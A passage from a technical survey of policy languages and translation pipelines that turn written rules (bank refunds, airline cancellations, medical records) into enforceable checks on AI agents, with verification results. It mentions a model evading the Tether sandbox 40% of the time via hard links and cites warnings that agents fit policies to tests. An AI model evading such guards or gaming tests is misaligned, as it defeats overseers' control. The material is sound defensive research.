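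InfoQ also describes a mistake that such an analysis might have caught. A bank caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A policy that adds up responses allows all three because no responses have arrived yet, while one that adds up requests denies the third. The two policies differ by one word, and a test that waits for each transfer to finish before sending the next would not distinguish them.

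### Following a chain of events in Datalog

Datalog comes from database research. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it in FORGE, a policy engine that records an agent's messages, tool calls and results together with which events may have influenced which. In Datalog the refund rule takes three lines:

```
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, charge, amount).
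Approved(charge) :- ApprovalGranted(charge, t), Now(n), n - t <= 30.
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, charge, amount), amount > 500, not Approved(charge).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line allows action a if it is a refund. The second counts a charge as approved if a supervisor granted approval at time t and no more than 30 minutes have passed. The third denies a refund above $500 if the charge isn't approved. FORGE uses deny-overrides, so the third line overrides the first. The surrounding software has to supply the basic facts, such as the time and the supervisor's decisions.

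Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so "not Approved" holds when no approval can be derived. The engine must therefore derive every approval before it evaluates "not Approved". Stratified negation requires that the rules can be ordered so that each fact is fully settled before another rule negates it. A policy in which approval depends on denial, and denial on the absence of approval, has no such order and is invalid.

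Datalog can also define a fact in terms of itself. Suppose the bank wants to stop its agent from emailing account data to outsiders:

```
Secret(e) :- ReadsAccountData(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)   :- EmailsOutsider(a), Secret(a).
```

An event is secret if it reads account data or depends on another secret event. An agent might look up an account, write a summary and pass it to a second agent, which drafts an email. The second condition applies at each step, so the email is secret however long the chain is.

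The result depends on how precisely the engine tracks what influenced what. FORGE treats each message from a language model as depending on everything in the conversation the model received. For a single agent in one long conversation, everything after the account look-up therefore counts as secret, even an email about branch opening hours. The approach is more precise when several agents work in parallel and only some of them have seen the data.

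Evaluating a Datalog policy always ends. The rules combine names and values already in the database without inventing new ones, so only finitely many facts can be derived, and the engine stops when another round of applying the rules adds none. Evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. FORGE also lets policies call outside functions, including classifiers, so evaluating a policy that uses them ends only if those calls finish too.

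This guarantee covers one request with one recorded history. Comparing two policies requires considering every possible history, and Oded Shmueli proved in 1987 that no procedure can make this comparison for all recursive Datalog programs. Palumbo and colleagues accordingly describe their offline analyses as useful but not always complete. The analyses can find redundant rules and contradictions between rules, but may leave some questions unanswered. Palumbo and colleagues also state that translating English into Datalog has no formal guarantee.

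### Rego, AgentSpec and Python

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a policy engine from Styra. Styra's *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* presents Rego as the more versatile language, suited to network rules and server configuration as well as application permissions. Rego can process arbitrary structured data, and its built-in functions include one that returns the day of the week and one that fetches data from another service during evaluation. The bank's ban on weekend wire transfers, which Dogwood can't express directly, takes one line in Rego. OPA is also more established than Cedar. InfoQ (2026) notes that OPA has graduated from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's programme for open-source software, which Cedar has only recently entered.

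Because of this breadth, Rego has no counterpart to Cedar's complete translation into solver formulas. Policy writers mostly check Rego with tests, which OPA's own tools can run. Tests are a weaker safeguard when a language model writes the policy. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may fit its policy to the existing tests and then fail badly in production. Google responded by adding formal verification to CEL, another language for writing policy conditions.

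Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, propose a rule format designed for agents. Each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. The refund rule might look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger refund_charge
check
    amount_above_500
    !same_charge_approved_in_30m
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger line activates the rule when the agent is about to issue a refund. Both conditions must hold for the rule to take effect, and the exclamation mark again means "not". The last instruction cancels the action. AgentSpec also lets the system run a different action, ask the user to confirm, or have the model re-examine its plan. Asking the user would be a mistake in the refund case, since the user is the bank's customer who wants the money. Having the model re-examine its plan leaves the decision to the model, which the rule was meant to restrain.

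AgentSpec rules are easy to read because programmers write the conditions for each domain separately, as ordinary code, and the rules refer to them by name. Almost all of the refund rule's logic is in the code for two named conditions. A reader of the rule can see that both conditions must hold, but not whether the second compares the charges.

A company can also skip policy languages and have a model write the checks in Python, as Zwerdling and colleagues do in their IBM pipeline. Python can express any check that a computer can perform. For the same reason, no procedure can correctly answer a question such as "does this ever allow a $900 refund?" for every Python program, a limit that follows from Rice's theorem (1953). An expert can still prove things about a particular program, especially a short one, but most teams will rely on tests and on reading the code.

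| Language | What a rule can depend on | What tools can establish before the policy runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | The current request and any facts that arrive with it | Whether one policy allows anything that another forbids, with an example if it does |
| Dogwood | The same, plus up to 24 hours of the session's history | Correct form and valid names, but no policy comparison for temporal conditions |
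| Datalog with recursion | Chains of recorded events of any length | That every evaluation ends, plus some contradictions and redundant rules |
| Rego | Any structured data, including data it fetches while running | Verdicts on chosen test cases |
| AgentSpec | Whatever the programmers' conditions compute | Correct form, but little about what the conditions mean |
| Python | Anything a program can compute | Verdicts on chosen test cases, or a proof that an expert builds for one program |

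Cedar does well in the last column partly because the difficult half of the refund rule is left out of the policy. The proof about A and B covers every possible set of recent approvals, but not the software that decides which approvals count as recent. For the refund rule, the bank can choose a Cedar policy that is fully analysable but relies on the bank's own record-keeping, or a Dogwood policy that contains the whole rule but that no solver can compare with another policy. If the bank has many simple limits and few rules about past events, it can write the simple ones in Cedar and use Dogwood for the rest.

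### Why OpenShell chose Cedar

NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source sandbox that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced on 9 November that the project was adopting Cedar for its sandbox policies. Raman gives three reasons: comparison of Cedar policies is decidable, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies.

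The team had already been working on comparing policies. In September, *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) described a policy prover for OpenShell. Long-running agents often need new permissions partway through a task, and Watson argues that human review of permissions does not scale to agents. A solver can instead check whether a proposed policy stays within an approved one, which is the same inclusion question as for the refund policies. In November, Raman still listed a prover as future work.

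The OpenShell team may find it hard to have both temporal policies and decidable comparison. Dogwood would be an easy next step because it accepts any Cedar policy, but Cedar's automated analysis would not cover any rules the team added about past events.

### Proofs about an engine with memory

Tether shows that some proof is still possible when rules refer to past events. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, built it for agents that run commands on a computer. Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the low-level operations and summarises them using a set of eleven abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". Tether makes the changes real if the policy allows every action, and discards them otherwise.

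Tether stores labels instead of searching a log. If an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory into the report file, and tries the upload again, Tether allows the first upload and denies the second, because the copying changed the file's label from Public to Sensitive. The label would survive any number of intermediate copies. Sistla and colleagues argue that policies based on an event history, as in Dogwood, can trace such a flow only through a fixed number of steps.

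They wrote the engine in Lean and proved four facts about it that hold for any policy:

- Adding permissive rules can't cancel a denial by an existing rule.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can override a denial by the second.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

A policy that denied everything would satisfy all four, so they show that the engine combines rules predictably but not that any given policy is sensible. To check a particular policy, a user can state an invariant, a condition that must hold however long the agent runs. A proof by induction shows that the condition holds at the start and that no allowed action can break it, which covers sequences of any length. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for a policy of 24 rules. One is that an agent that has seen sensitive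 or untrusted data can no longer raise its own privileges.

Unlike Cedar's comparisons, these proof attempts aren't guaranteed to produce an answer. A language model drafts either a proof or a counterexample, and Lean checks the draft and rejects it if it is wrong. If the model finds neither within its search limit, the question remains unanswered.

All of these results are about abstract actions, and the proofs don't cover the component that translates real commands into those actions. In early tests, a model trying to get around Tether succeeded 40% of the time, partly because the component missed hard links, which give one file two names. After two rounds of fixes, the rate fell to zero. The theorems were true throughout, since they describe what the engine does with the actions it receives.

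The component can also infer data flows that did not happen. If a command reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. A text search across the whole disk opens secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks what it does next. Such searches caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in 1,590 harmless runs. Tether stopped all 344 attacks in the same evaluation. Sistla and colleagues included only runs in which Tether can model every action. They had also refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so new tasks might produce more false alarms.

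People still have to decide what the labels should be. One of the seven invariants is that sensitive data never reaches an unapproved outside address. If the bank forgets to label a file of customer complaints and the default label is Public, the agent can upload the file anywhere the policy allows public data to go, and the theorem will still be true.

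## How a document is translated into policy code

A language model can write a policy from a single prompt, but the result is often missing or wrong, so developers add steps before and after the model. AWS's service for writing Dogwood policies is typical. According to AWS, the service first splits a document into single requirements and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. A model then translates the rest, and Dogwood's compiler checks each translation. If the compiler rejects a policy, the service sends the error messages back to the model, which tries again for a limited number of rounds.

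### One sentence, step by step

The bank's document says that the agent may issue refunds only during business hours, defined as 9 am to 5 pm UTC, and only up to $2,500. AWS publishes the finished policy for this sentence but not the intermediate drafts, so the ones below are reconstructions that use the tool names from the earlier Dogwood example.

The first step splits the sentence into two requirements:

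- The agent may issue a refund only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC.
- The agent may issue a refund only if the amount is $2,500 or less.

The second step checks whether Dogwood can express each of them. One depends on the time of day and the other on an argument of the refund tool, so both go on to translation. A phrase such as "on business days" would not have reached this point. The document's definition doesn't mention days, so the finished policy will allow a refund at noon on a Sunday, which the bank may or may not want.

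Before it can write code, the model needs to know which names exist. Ordinary software builds the schema from the tools' descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A simplified entry for the refund tool looks like this:

```
action "Bank___refund_charge" appliesTo {
    principal: [OAuthUser],
    resource: [Gateway],
    context: {
        input: { account: String, chargeId: String, amount: Long },
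        system: { now: datetime }
    }
};
```

"Long" means a whole number. The entry doesn't say whether the number counts dollars or cents, so the compiler can't check that either.

Suppose the model's first draft is right except that it calls the amount "refundAmount". The compiler finds no such field in the schema and rejects the draft. The service gives the model the requirement again together with the error, and the second draft passes:

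```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___refund_charge",
    resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 2500 }
when {
    context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("9h") &&
    context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("17h")
};
```

The model could also have removed the error in its second draft by deleting the line about the amount. That code would be valid and would pass, but it would permit refunds of any size during business hours.

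The finished policy contains both requirements, although the first step had separated them. AWS doesn't explain how they are recombined. The author wants to allow only refund requests that are made during business hours and are for $2,500 or less. If the model turned each requirement into its own permit, the engine would allow requests that met either one, because AWS's rules for combining policies require only one matching permit. The first permit would allow a $2,600 refund at noon, and the second would allow a $40 refund at midnight.

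The word "only" causes a related problem. The code expresses it as a permit with conditions, which works as long as no other permit covers refunds. If the bank's policy already had a general permit for refunds, like the one in the Cedar example, the new permit would change nothing, and the agent could refund $400 at midnight. Two prohibitions, one for each requirement, would hold regardless of what else the policy permits. AWS also uses a permit for the bank's rule against transfers by callers the agent hasn't verified, so that rule works only if no other permit covers transfers.

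The service returns each policy next to the requirement it came from, so that someone can compare the two. The older service, which produces Cedar, keeps its drafts for seven days. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* recommends reviewing the drafts, then running them in a mode that records verdicts without enforcing them. When a user adds a policy, Cedar's analyser checks it again and by default blocks any policy with a problem. AWS also offers a setting that ignores the analyser's findings.

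### ToolGuard attaches rules to tools

In ToolGuard, an IBM pipeline by Zwerdling and colleagues, a model lists the rules that apply to each tool and copies the supporting passages from the document. In response to further prompts, it looks for rules it missed, splits compound rules and merges duplicates. It then reviews each rule and archives any that a guard couldn't check from the tool's arguments, the conversation or a look-up in the company's data. One airline passage, for example, produces three rules for the cancellation tool, which cover free cancellation within 24 hours or after the airline cancels, the insurance requirement for cheaper tickets in other cases, and the customer's explicit confirmation.

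Next, the model writes examples in English of requests that comply with each rule and requests that violate it. An expert can edit the rules and examples in an interface that also shows which parts of the document no rule covers. ToolGuard produces code after this step. Ordinary software first generates a skeleton of data types and empty functions, which is more than 800 lines long in the airline case. A model then turns the examples into tests and fills in one Python function per rule, retrying until a type checker accepts the code and the tests pass, or until it runs out of attempts. The model invents data for some tests, such as a fake seat look-up reply showing two free seats to test a booking for three passengers.

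Zwerdling and colleagues measured both halves of the process on the airline policy. In the first half, GPT-4o identified relevant passages with 0.88 precision and 0.77 recall, so it missed nearly a quarter of them. Adding unrelated retail rules to the document lowered the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.80 to 0.65. This supports AWS's advice to remove background and commentary from a document before translating it.

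For the second half, the team wrote 61 tests by hand. GPT-4.1's code passed an average of 82% of them when it worked from a human-made list of rules, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's list. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Failures were more common on tests of permitted requests. The team traced this to faulty code that stopped a guard from finishing, so a bad translation here is more likely to block permitted requests than to allow prohibited ones.

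ToolGuard lets a call proceed only if every function for that tool approves it. This avoids the problem with separate permits, because splitting the bank's sentence into two functions still enforces both halves. But it can be too strict for rules joined by "or". If one function requires a cancellation to be within 24 hours and another requires that the airline cancelled the flight, a customer who meets only one condition is refused. The function for each rule has to account for the alternatives.

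Langflow, a tool for building agents, includes ToolGuard as a feature (Langflow, 2026). The user generates the Python code in one mode, reviews it, and switches to another mode to enforce it. Langflow advises writing each policy as a single restrictive rule that software can check before a tool call, which leaves most of the work of splitting the document into rules to the user.

### Sondera adds a second model as critic

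*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline from the company Sondera that produces policies in the Cedar language. Its inputs are policy documents and the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro writes the policies, and two critics check them. The "hard" critic is Cedar's own software, which looks for bad syntax, names missing from the schema, rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect. It can send errors back up to three times. The "soft" critic is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which uses a list of criteria to judge whether the code matches the original English. The loop ends when the policies satisfy both critics.

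The soft critic checks the draft against the source text, so it could catch errors the compiler can't, such as the loss of the $2,500 limit. But it is a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the code, so it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Mondl and colleagues tried the pipeline on a set of rules for medical records, but they don't report how many mistakes each critic caught.

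Sondera's published medical policy starts with one permit that allows everything, and all its other rules are prohibitions. Splitting a sentence into two prohibitions is therefore safe. But if the model misses a rule, the agent can do whatever that rule would have forbidden.

One of the medical rules also shows a limit of checking names. It is meant to stop the agent from searching clinical records without specifying a patient. The schema declares the tool's arguments as a single text value, so the compiler can't check names inside it. The rule looks in that text for a patient identifier with the value "null", so it doesn't block a search that leaves out the identifier altogether. For some other tools, Mondl and colleagues declare separate fields, which lets Cedar compare their values directly.

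### Extracting six fields before writing Rego

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, put an extra step between the English and the code. Their pipeline, built at Apple, first replaces pronouns with the nouns they refer to and separates statements that grant permission from statements that deny it. A model then fills in six fields for each statement. For the refund sentence, they might look like this:

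| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Allow |
| Subject | Agent |
| Action | Issue |
| Resource | Refund |
| Condition | Between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, and amount at most $2,500 |
| Purpose | None stated |

Software checks the fields against an organisation's list of valid values and stops if the subject, action or resource is missing. A reviewer can also spot a missing condition more easily in the fields than in code. The model then writes Rego, which the pipeline compiles, checks for style and tests.

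Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tried this on 485 English access-control statements from ACRE, a dataset researchers have used since 2013. They don't name the model they used. The pipeline accepted 389 statements as clear enough to code, and 371 of the resulting policies (95.3%) compiled. It also generated positive tests, which are requests the policy should allow, and negative tests, which are requests it should deny. When a model wrote the tests, 82.2% of the compiled policies passed the positive tests and 98.9% passed the negative ones. When fixed rules generated the tests, the figures were 62.1% and 97.1%.

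The negative tests are much easier to pass, since a policy that denies everything passes them all. The positive result is more informative. It means that 305 of the original 485 statements, or 63%, led to a policy that passed. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the positive failures to poor tests rather than poor policies. They may be right, but if the tests fail good policies, passing them is also weak evidence that a policy is correct.

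*Structured Decomposition*, by the same two authors, compares a later version of the pipeline, using Claude as the model, with a single prompt asking Claude for Rego. The comparison uses the 372 ACRE statements whose annotations include a subject, an action and a resource. The single prompt produced code for 77 of them, and the pipeline produced code for 206. The table gives results for all 372 statements and for the 77 that both methods coded.

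| Check | Single prompt, all 372 | Pipeline, all 372 | Single prompt, shared 77 | Pipeline, shared 77 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiles | 20.7% | 54.0% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Passes style check | 17.5% | 53.8% | 84.4% | 96.1% |
| Passes positive test | 17.7% | 51.3% | 85.7% | 92.2% |
| Passes negative test | 19.9% | 53.2% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| Passes all four | 15.3% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 90.9% |

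The pipeline's lead over the single prompt is 130 statements (187 against 57). The single prompt produced no code for 117 of these, and only 13 come from better code for the 77 statements they shared. Oddly, Claude returned nothing usable for 295 statements when the prompt asked only for code, and a slightly different prompt might have closed much of the gap. The comparison also removes every part of the pipeline at once, so it can't show which steps helped.

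The pipeline rejected 166 statements for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, even though the dataset's annotators had found all three in each. Someone would have to code these statements by hand or rewrite them.

### Dropped qualifiers

A qualifier is a phrase that narrows a rule, such as "their own" in "patients may view their own records". If the translator drops it, the code is still valid, but every patient can view every record. *Structured Decomposition* counted how often qualifiers were dropped in the 77 shared policies. The single prompt kept the ownership condition in two of five policies and a condition on status, such as "pending", in five of nine. The pipeline kept all of them.

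The pipeline runs two fixed checks outside the model to catch conditions that the code leaves out. The first looks for ownership phrases in the original English and then for a matching comparison in the code, such as one between the record's owner and the person making the request. The second does the same for words such as "pending", "upcoming" and "in transit". If a comparison is missing, the pipeline sends the model an error that names it.

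These checks are sensible and easy to run, but the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well they work, because they come from only 14 cases and measure whether the code contains a condition that the pipeline had already required. A condition can also be present but wrong, for example if it compares the requester with the record's creator instead of the patient. And the checks cover only two kinds of qualifier. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* warns that models also drop phrases such as "for their team" and turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. It leaves conditions such as "during business hours" to future work, so neither check would detect that the opening hours were missing from the refund policy's code.

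Prohibitions can be lost in a similar way. For five of eight statements that forbid something, the single prompt produced no working prohibition and typically relied on default-deny, which blocks the action only until another rule permits it. The pipeline produced a working prohibition for seven of the eight.

### Why the tests agree with the code

If the model misreads "$2,500 or less" as "less than $2,500", it writes the code and then the tests from that misreading.

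| Refund request | Test expects | Code returns | Author's intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,499 at noon | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $2,500 at noon | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| $2,501 at noon | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| $100 at 8 pm | Deny | Deny | Deny |

All four tests pass, including the one whose expected answer is wrong. In the earlier notation, I is the set of requests the author means to allow and P is the set the code allows. Let R be the set allowed under the model's reading of the document. The tests compare P with R, so they all pass if P = R, however much R differs from I. More tests based on the same reading can reveal only cases where the code doesn't match that reading.

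*Structured Decomposition* ties the tests even more closely to the code. Its software reads the conditions in the generated policy and adds any missing fields to the positive test, so that the request satisfies them all. If the code contains a condition that the English doesn't, the test may gain a matching field and pass. In negative tests, if the code would allow a request meant to be denied, the software changes the request until the code denies it.

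The repair is useful because a model sometimes writes a poor test, such as one in which the "wrong" patient owns the record. But it can also remove a good test. If the code omitted the ownership condition, a test in which one patient requests another's record would expose the mistake, yet the software would alter that request. The paper says its measure of correctness is weaker than full agreement with the author's intent. Both papers list separating test writing from code writing as future work, to reduce shared errors.

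Research on ordinary programs suggests that separating test writing from code writing helps, but not enough. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for three sets of programming tasks, then asked each model for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation with only the task description. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. The percentages may not carry over to policy code, because the team deliberately chose faults that were hard to find and policy code is usually simpler than these programs. But the tests typically ran more than 95% of the lines of code and still missed most of the faults, so high coverage is weak evidence that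 code is correct.

Clearer instructions don't solve the problem either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults, even with explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour and inputs that trigger the faults.

ToolGuard generates its tests before its code, so the code can't influence the tests. But both are based on the same model-written examples, so a misreading in an example can cause the same error in both. Expert review of the examples is the best safeguard, because a bank manager can easily correct a statement like "a refund of exactly $2,500 violates the rule."

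A person and a compiler can also misread a policy in the same way. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared the rules their compiler produced from an airline policy with rules they had written by hand. The handwritten rules matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, but a separate review of refusals found at least four mistakes. The policy prohibits flight changes for basic economy customers but lets them upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. Both sets of rules blocked these upgrades, so comparing them couldn't reveal the error.

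### What the repair loops fix

The systems differ in which errors they send back to the model and in how they check meaning.

| System | Language | Errors that go back to the model | Check on meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS's document service | Dogwood | Bad syntax, unknown names | A person compares each policy with its sentence |
| AWS's older service | Cedar | The same, plus impossible conditions and rules that allow or deny everything | Human review and a trial without enforcement |
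| ToolGuard | Python | Type errors, failed tests | Examples that an expert can edit |
| Sondera | Cedar | Bad syntax, unknown names, contradictions, rules with no effect | A second model |
| Prose2Policy | Rego | Style problems | Generated tests |
| *Structured Decomposition* | Rego | Bad syntax, style problems, missing ownership or status conditions | Generated tests, adjusted to the code |

Compilers are good at catching syntax errors and unknown names because they give an exact answer and show where the problem is. When the loop runs out of rounds, the failure is at least visible, as with the 18 Prose2Policy statements that never compiled.

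Contradictions are harder to repair. The earlier refund permit requires customers to be both Gold and Platinum, but according to AWS, the intended condition was "or". The model could also remove the contradiction by deleting either tier. The policy would then pass Cedar's analysis but block one of the two groups it should serve.

In Yu and colleagues' system, a 26-billion-parameter model extracts rules by choosing from a fixed list of conditions and tools, and ordinary software then repairs or rejects them. They found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules (37%) for an airline and 7 of 53 (13%) for a retailer, although none of the rules named a tool that doesn't exist. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Other rules required the customer's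 approval for simple look-ups, or depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have.

To see what the checks contributed, the team ran a fresh set of candidates with the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. With every check on, none of the rules had these defects. A larger model made similar mistakes. Six of its 91 airline candidates depended on missing arguments, and another rule would have blocked every call.

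Cedar's solver probably wouldn't flag the authentication rule, because it treats "the customer is authenticated" as a fact that can be true or false, and the rule allows requests in which it is true. Detecting the deadlock requires knowing which tools can make it true, so a person has to write a table with that information for Yu and colleagues' software.

Yu and colleagues' structural checks missed a reversed rule for a telecoms company. The policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule prohibited sending a request while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check because its condition and tool both existed and it could operate. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

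## Checking a translation against what the author meant

Yu and colleagues caught the reversed telecoms rule because they had recordings of agents handling the same task correctly. A bank that has just written its first policy has no such recordings, only an English document and some code. A solver compares code with other code, so it can't check the bank's code against I, the set of requests the author means to allow.

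Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, describe this as a paradox. Existing tools can compile a complete and unambiguous specification without a language model, but an ambiguous one provides nothing definite to check the model's interpretation against. This slightly overstates the problem, because people who can't write a complete specification can often still recognise a mistake. Still, it explains why every practical method compares the code with some substitute for I, which means a passing check shows only that the code matches the substitute.

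### Floors and ceilings

As a substitute for what the author meant, *AutoCedar* builds a target from small approved statements before any model writes the policy. Its running example is a musician who shares a new album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download any track that is not under embargo. Fans may stream tracks after their release. The app denies everything else.

The system builds the target in four steps:

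1. A model proposes the schema in small pieces, each declaring one type of entity, one attribute or one action.
2. The model maps each sentence to the requests it affects. The embargo sentence restricts every download, including the producer's. The sentence "The producer may also download any track" could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may download, but the map treats it as a separate right.
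3. The model writes a short Cedar condition for each sentence, such as "the track is not under embargo".
4. Ordinary software combines the conditions into floors and ceilings.

A reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves or rejects each piece of the schema, the map and each condition. Each condition appears in plain English next to its source sentence.

Downloads have two floors. The policy must allow a member of the album's band to download a track that isn't under embargo, and it must allow the producer to do the same. The ceiling allows only these downloads, because the document says the app denies everything else. If a document doesn't say whether its list of permissions is complete, the system asks the reviewer. If the list is incomplete, the ceiling consists only of the explicit restrictions, and the policy may allow or deny anything between the floor and the ceiling.

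For each kind of request, let L be the set of requests in any floor, U the set that every ceiling allows, and P the set that the final policy allows. The policy passes if

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

A model now writes the policy, and Cedar's solver checks that P contains everything in L and nothing outside U. If P leaves out a request in L, the model receives that request as a counterexample, with an instruction to loosen the policy. If P contains a request outside U, the instruction is to tighten the policy. L and U stay fixed, so the model can't pass the check by changing them.

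To demonstrate a failure, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the system told the model to tighten the policy. In a real run on the requirements of CyberChair, a conference-management system, the first draft was too strict and stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. After the model was told to loosen the policy, the second draft passed all 79 checks.

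If the target is right, meaning that L ⊆ I ⊆ U, it also limits errors to the gap between L and U. Suppose the policy allows a request that the author would deny. The request is in P, so it is in U. It isn't in I, so it isn't in L. The same reasoning applies to a request that the policy wrongly denies. For album downloads there is no gap, so P must equal I.

This guarantee doesn't cover actions that the document never mentions, because they have no floor or ceiling. If the schema included an action for deleting tracks, and the model added a rule that let fans do it, no check against the target would reject that rule.

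*AutoCedar* points out that joining the floors would be enough to produce a policy that passes any target the system builds. Writing the final policy is therefore easier than making sure that L ⊆ I ⊆ U, which no solver can check.

### An error in the schema

A misreading is most dangerous in the schema, because every later check uses the schema's vocabulary. A model could represent band membership by giving each user a role and writing the download condition as `principal.role == "band member"`. A member of any band could then download the album. The floor, the ceiling and the final policy would all contain the same mistake, so no later check could detect it, and the reviewer has to catch it in the schema.

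The model avoided this error in the actual run. It gave each track an album, each album a band and each band a set of members, so it could write the download condition as `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)`, which excludes members of other bands.

But the same run has a similar problem with the producer. The approved condition checks only whether the user is marked as a producer, so the producer of someone else's album could download the tracks. *AutoCedar* uses this condition to show how a later correction works. The reviewer withdraws approval of that one condition, the model adds a producer field to the album, and the other conditions stay approved. The reviewer in this run was a language model, and it had approved a condition that would probably surprise the musician, even though the document was only six sentences long.

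### How often the target was right

Three experiments in *AutoCedar* test different parts of the process. The first supplied a schema and a formal target for each of 221 tasks, so the models didn't have to interpret any English to build the target. The system produced a passing policy for every task, averaging 1.7 attempts with GPT-5.5 and 2.5 with Claude Haiku 4.5, so models can evidently meet a formal target once they have one. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 on its first try without seeing the target. Repeated attempts with the verifier's ordinary output raised this to 94, and adding the instructions to tighten or loosen the policy raised it to 100.

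The second experiment compared each generated policy with a "gold" policy, a reference that stands in for the author's intent, across 200 cases from 43 fields. The researchers designed outlines by hand, expanded them with a language model and reviewed the result. They then sampled combinations of rules. Ordinary software compiled each combination into a gold policy and schema, and a language model rewrote it as an English requirement. GPT-6-Luna generated policies in two ways, through the full system and from a direct request, and had the gold schema both times.

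The full system matched the gold policy exactly in 178 cases (89%), against 132 (66%) for direct generation. Three of its runs didn't finish. In the other 19 misses, the policy passed every check against its own target, but the target was wrong. The floor included requests that the gold policy denies in 16 cases, the ceiling excluded requests that it allows in two, and one case had both faults. A passing check was misleading in 19 of 197 completed runs, or about one in ten. Most of these errors made the policy too permissive, because the solver forces the policy to allow too much when the floor is too generous.

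The English in this experiment came from a precise specification, so it is more explicit than a typical company document. Supplying the gold schema also removed the kind of error in the band-member example. Both choices probably make the 89% higher than a bank should expect from its own handbook.

The third experiment used real requirements documents, and each method had to generate its own schema. The researchers took 316 requests and their expected decisions from existing annotations, then translated the requests by hand into each schema where possible.

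| Source of requests | Requests | Full system: expressible | Full system: correct | Direct: expressible | Direct: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course registration | 67 | 58 | 58 | 47 | 42 |
| Conference management | 41 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| Healthcare | 208 | 181 | 179 | 189 | 51 |
| Total | 316 | 270 | 268 | 253 | 109 |

The full system correctly decided 268 of the 270 expressible requests (99%), or 85% of all 316 requests. Some of the 46 inexpressible requests came from sentences that describe a workflow instead of a permission, so not all of them are due to the schema.

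Most of direct generation's errors come from the healthcare document. Its schema for that document had generic resources and broad actions, so it could express slightly more requests but lost the distinctions needed to decide them. On the other two documents, direct generation got 58 of 64 expressible requests right.

### Translating there and back

Another approach is to translate the policy into English and back. Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 AWS access policies, then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone in a fresh conversation. Because the original is also code, a solver can compare it with the rebuilt policy.

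Models without step-by-step reasoning rebuilt between 15.4% and 45.8% of the policies with exactly the same permissions. Most reasoning models rebuilt between 86.4% and 93.7%, but one, a version of Claude, rebuilt only 36.0%. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Fluent explanations were a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers also had each model explain its rebuilt policy, then compared that explanation with the first. The reasoning models' two explanations were 91% to 96% similar on an automatic measure, even for the model that rebuilt barely a third of the policies. The same models correctly predicted only 59% to 68% of decisions on individual requests. Half the requests were allowed, so guessing would have got about 50% right.

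A bank's rules start in English, so checking their translation takes more steps. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then used a solver to compare the two logical versions. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. Before any repairs, the two versions matched for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject.

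This check has a blind spot in the translation that the bank cares about most, the first one. Suppose the first translation of the refund rule drops the words "of that same charge":

- Original rule: a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval of that same charge within the previous 30 minutes.
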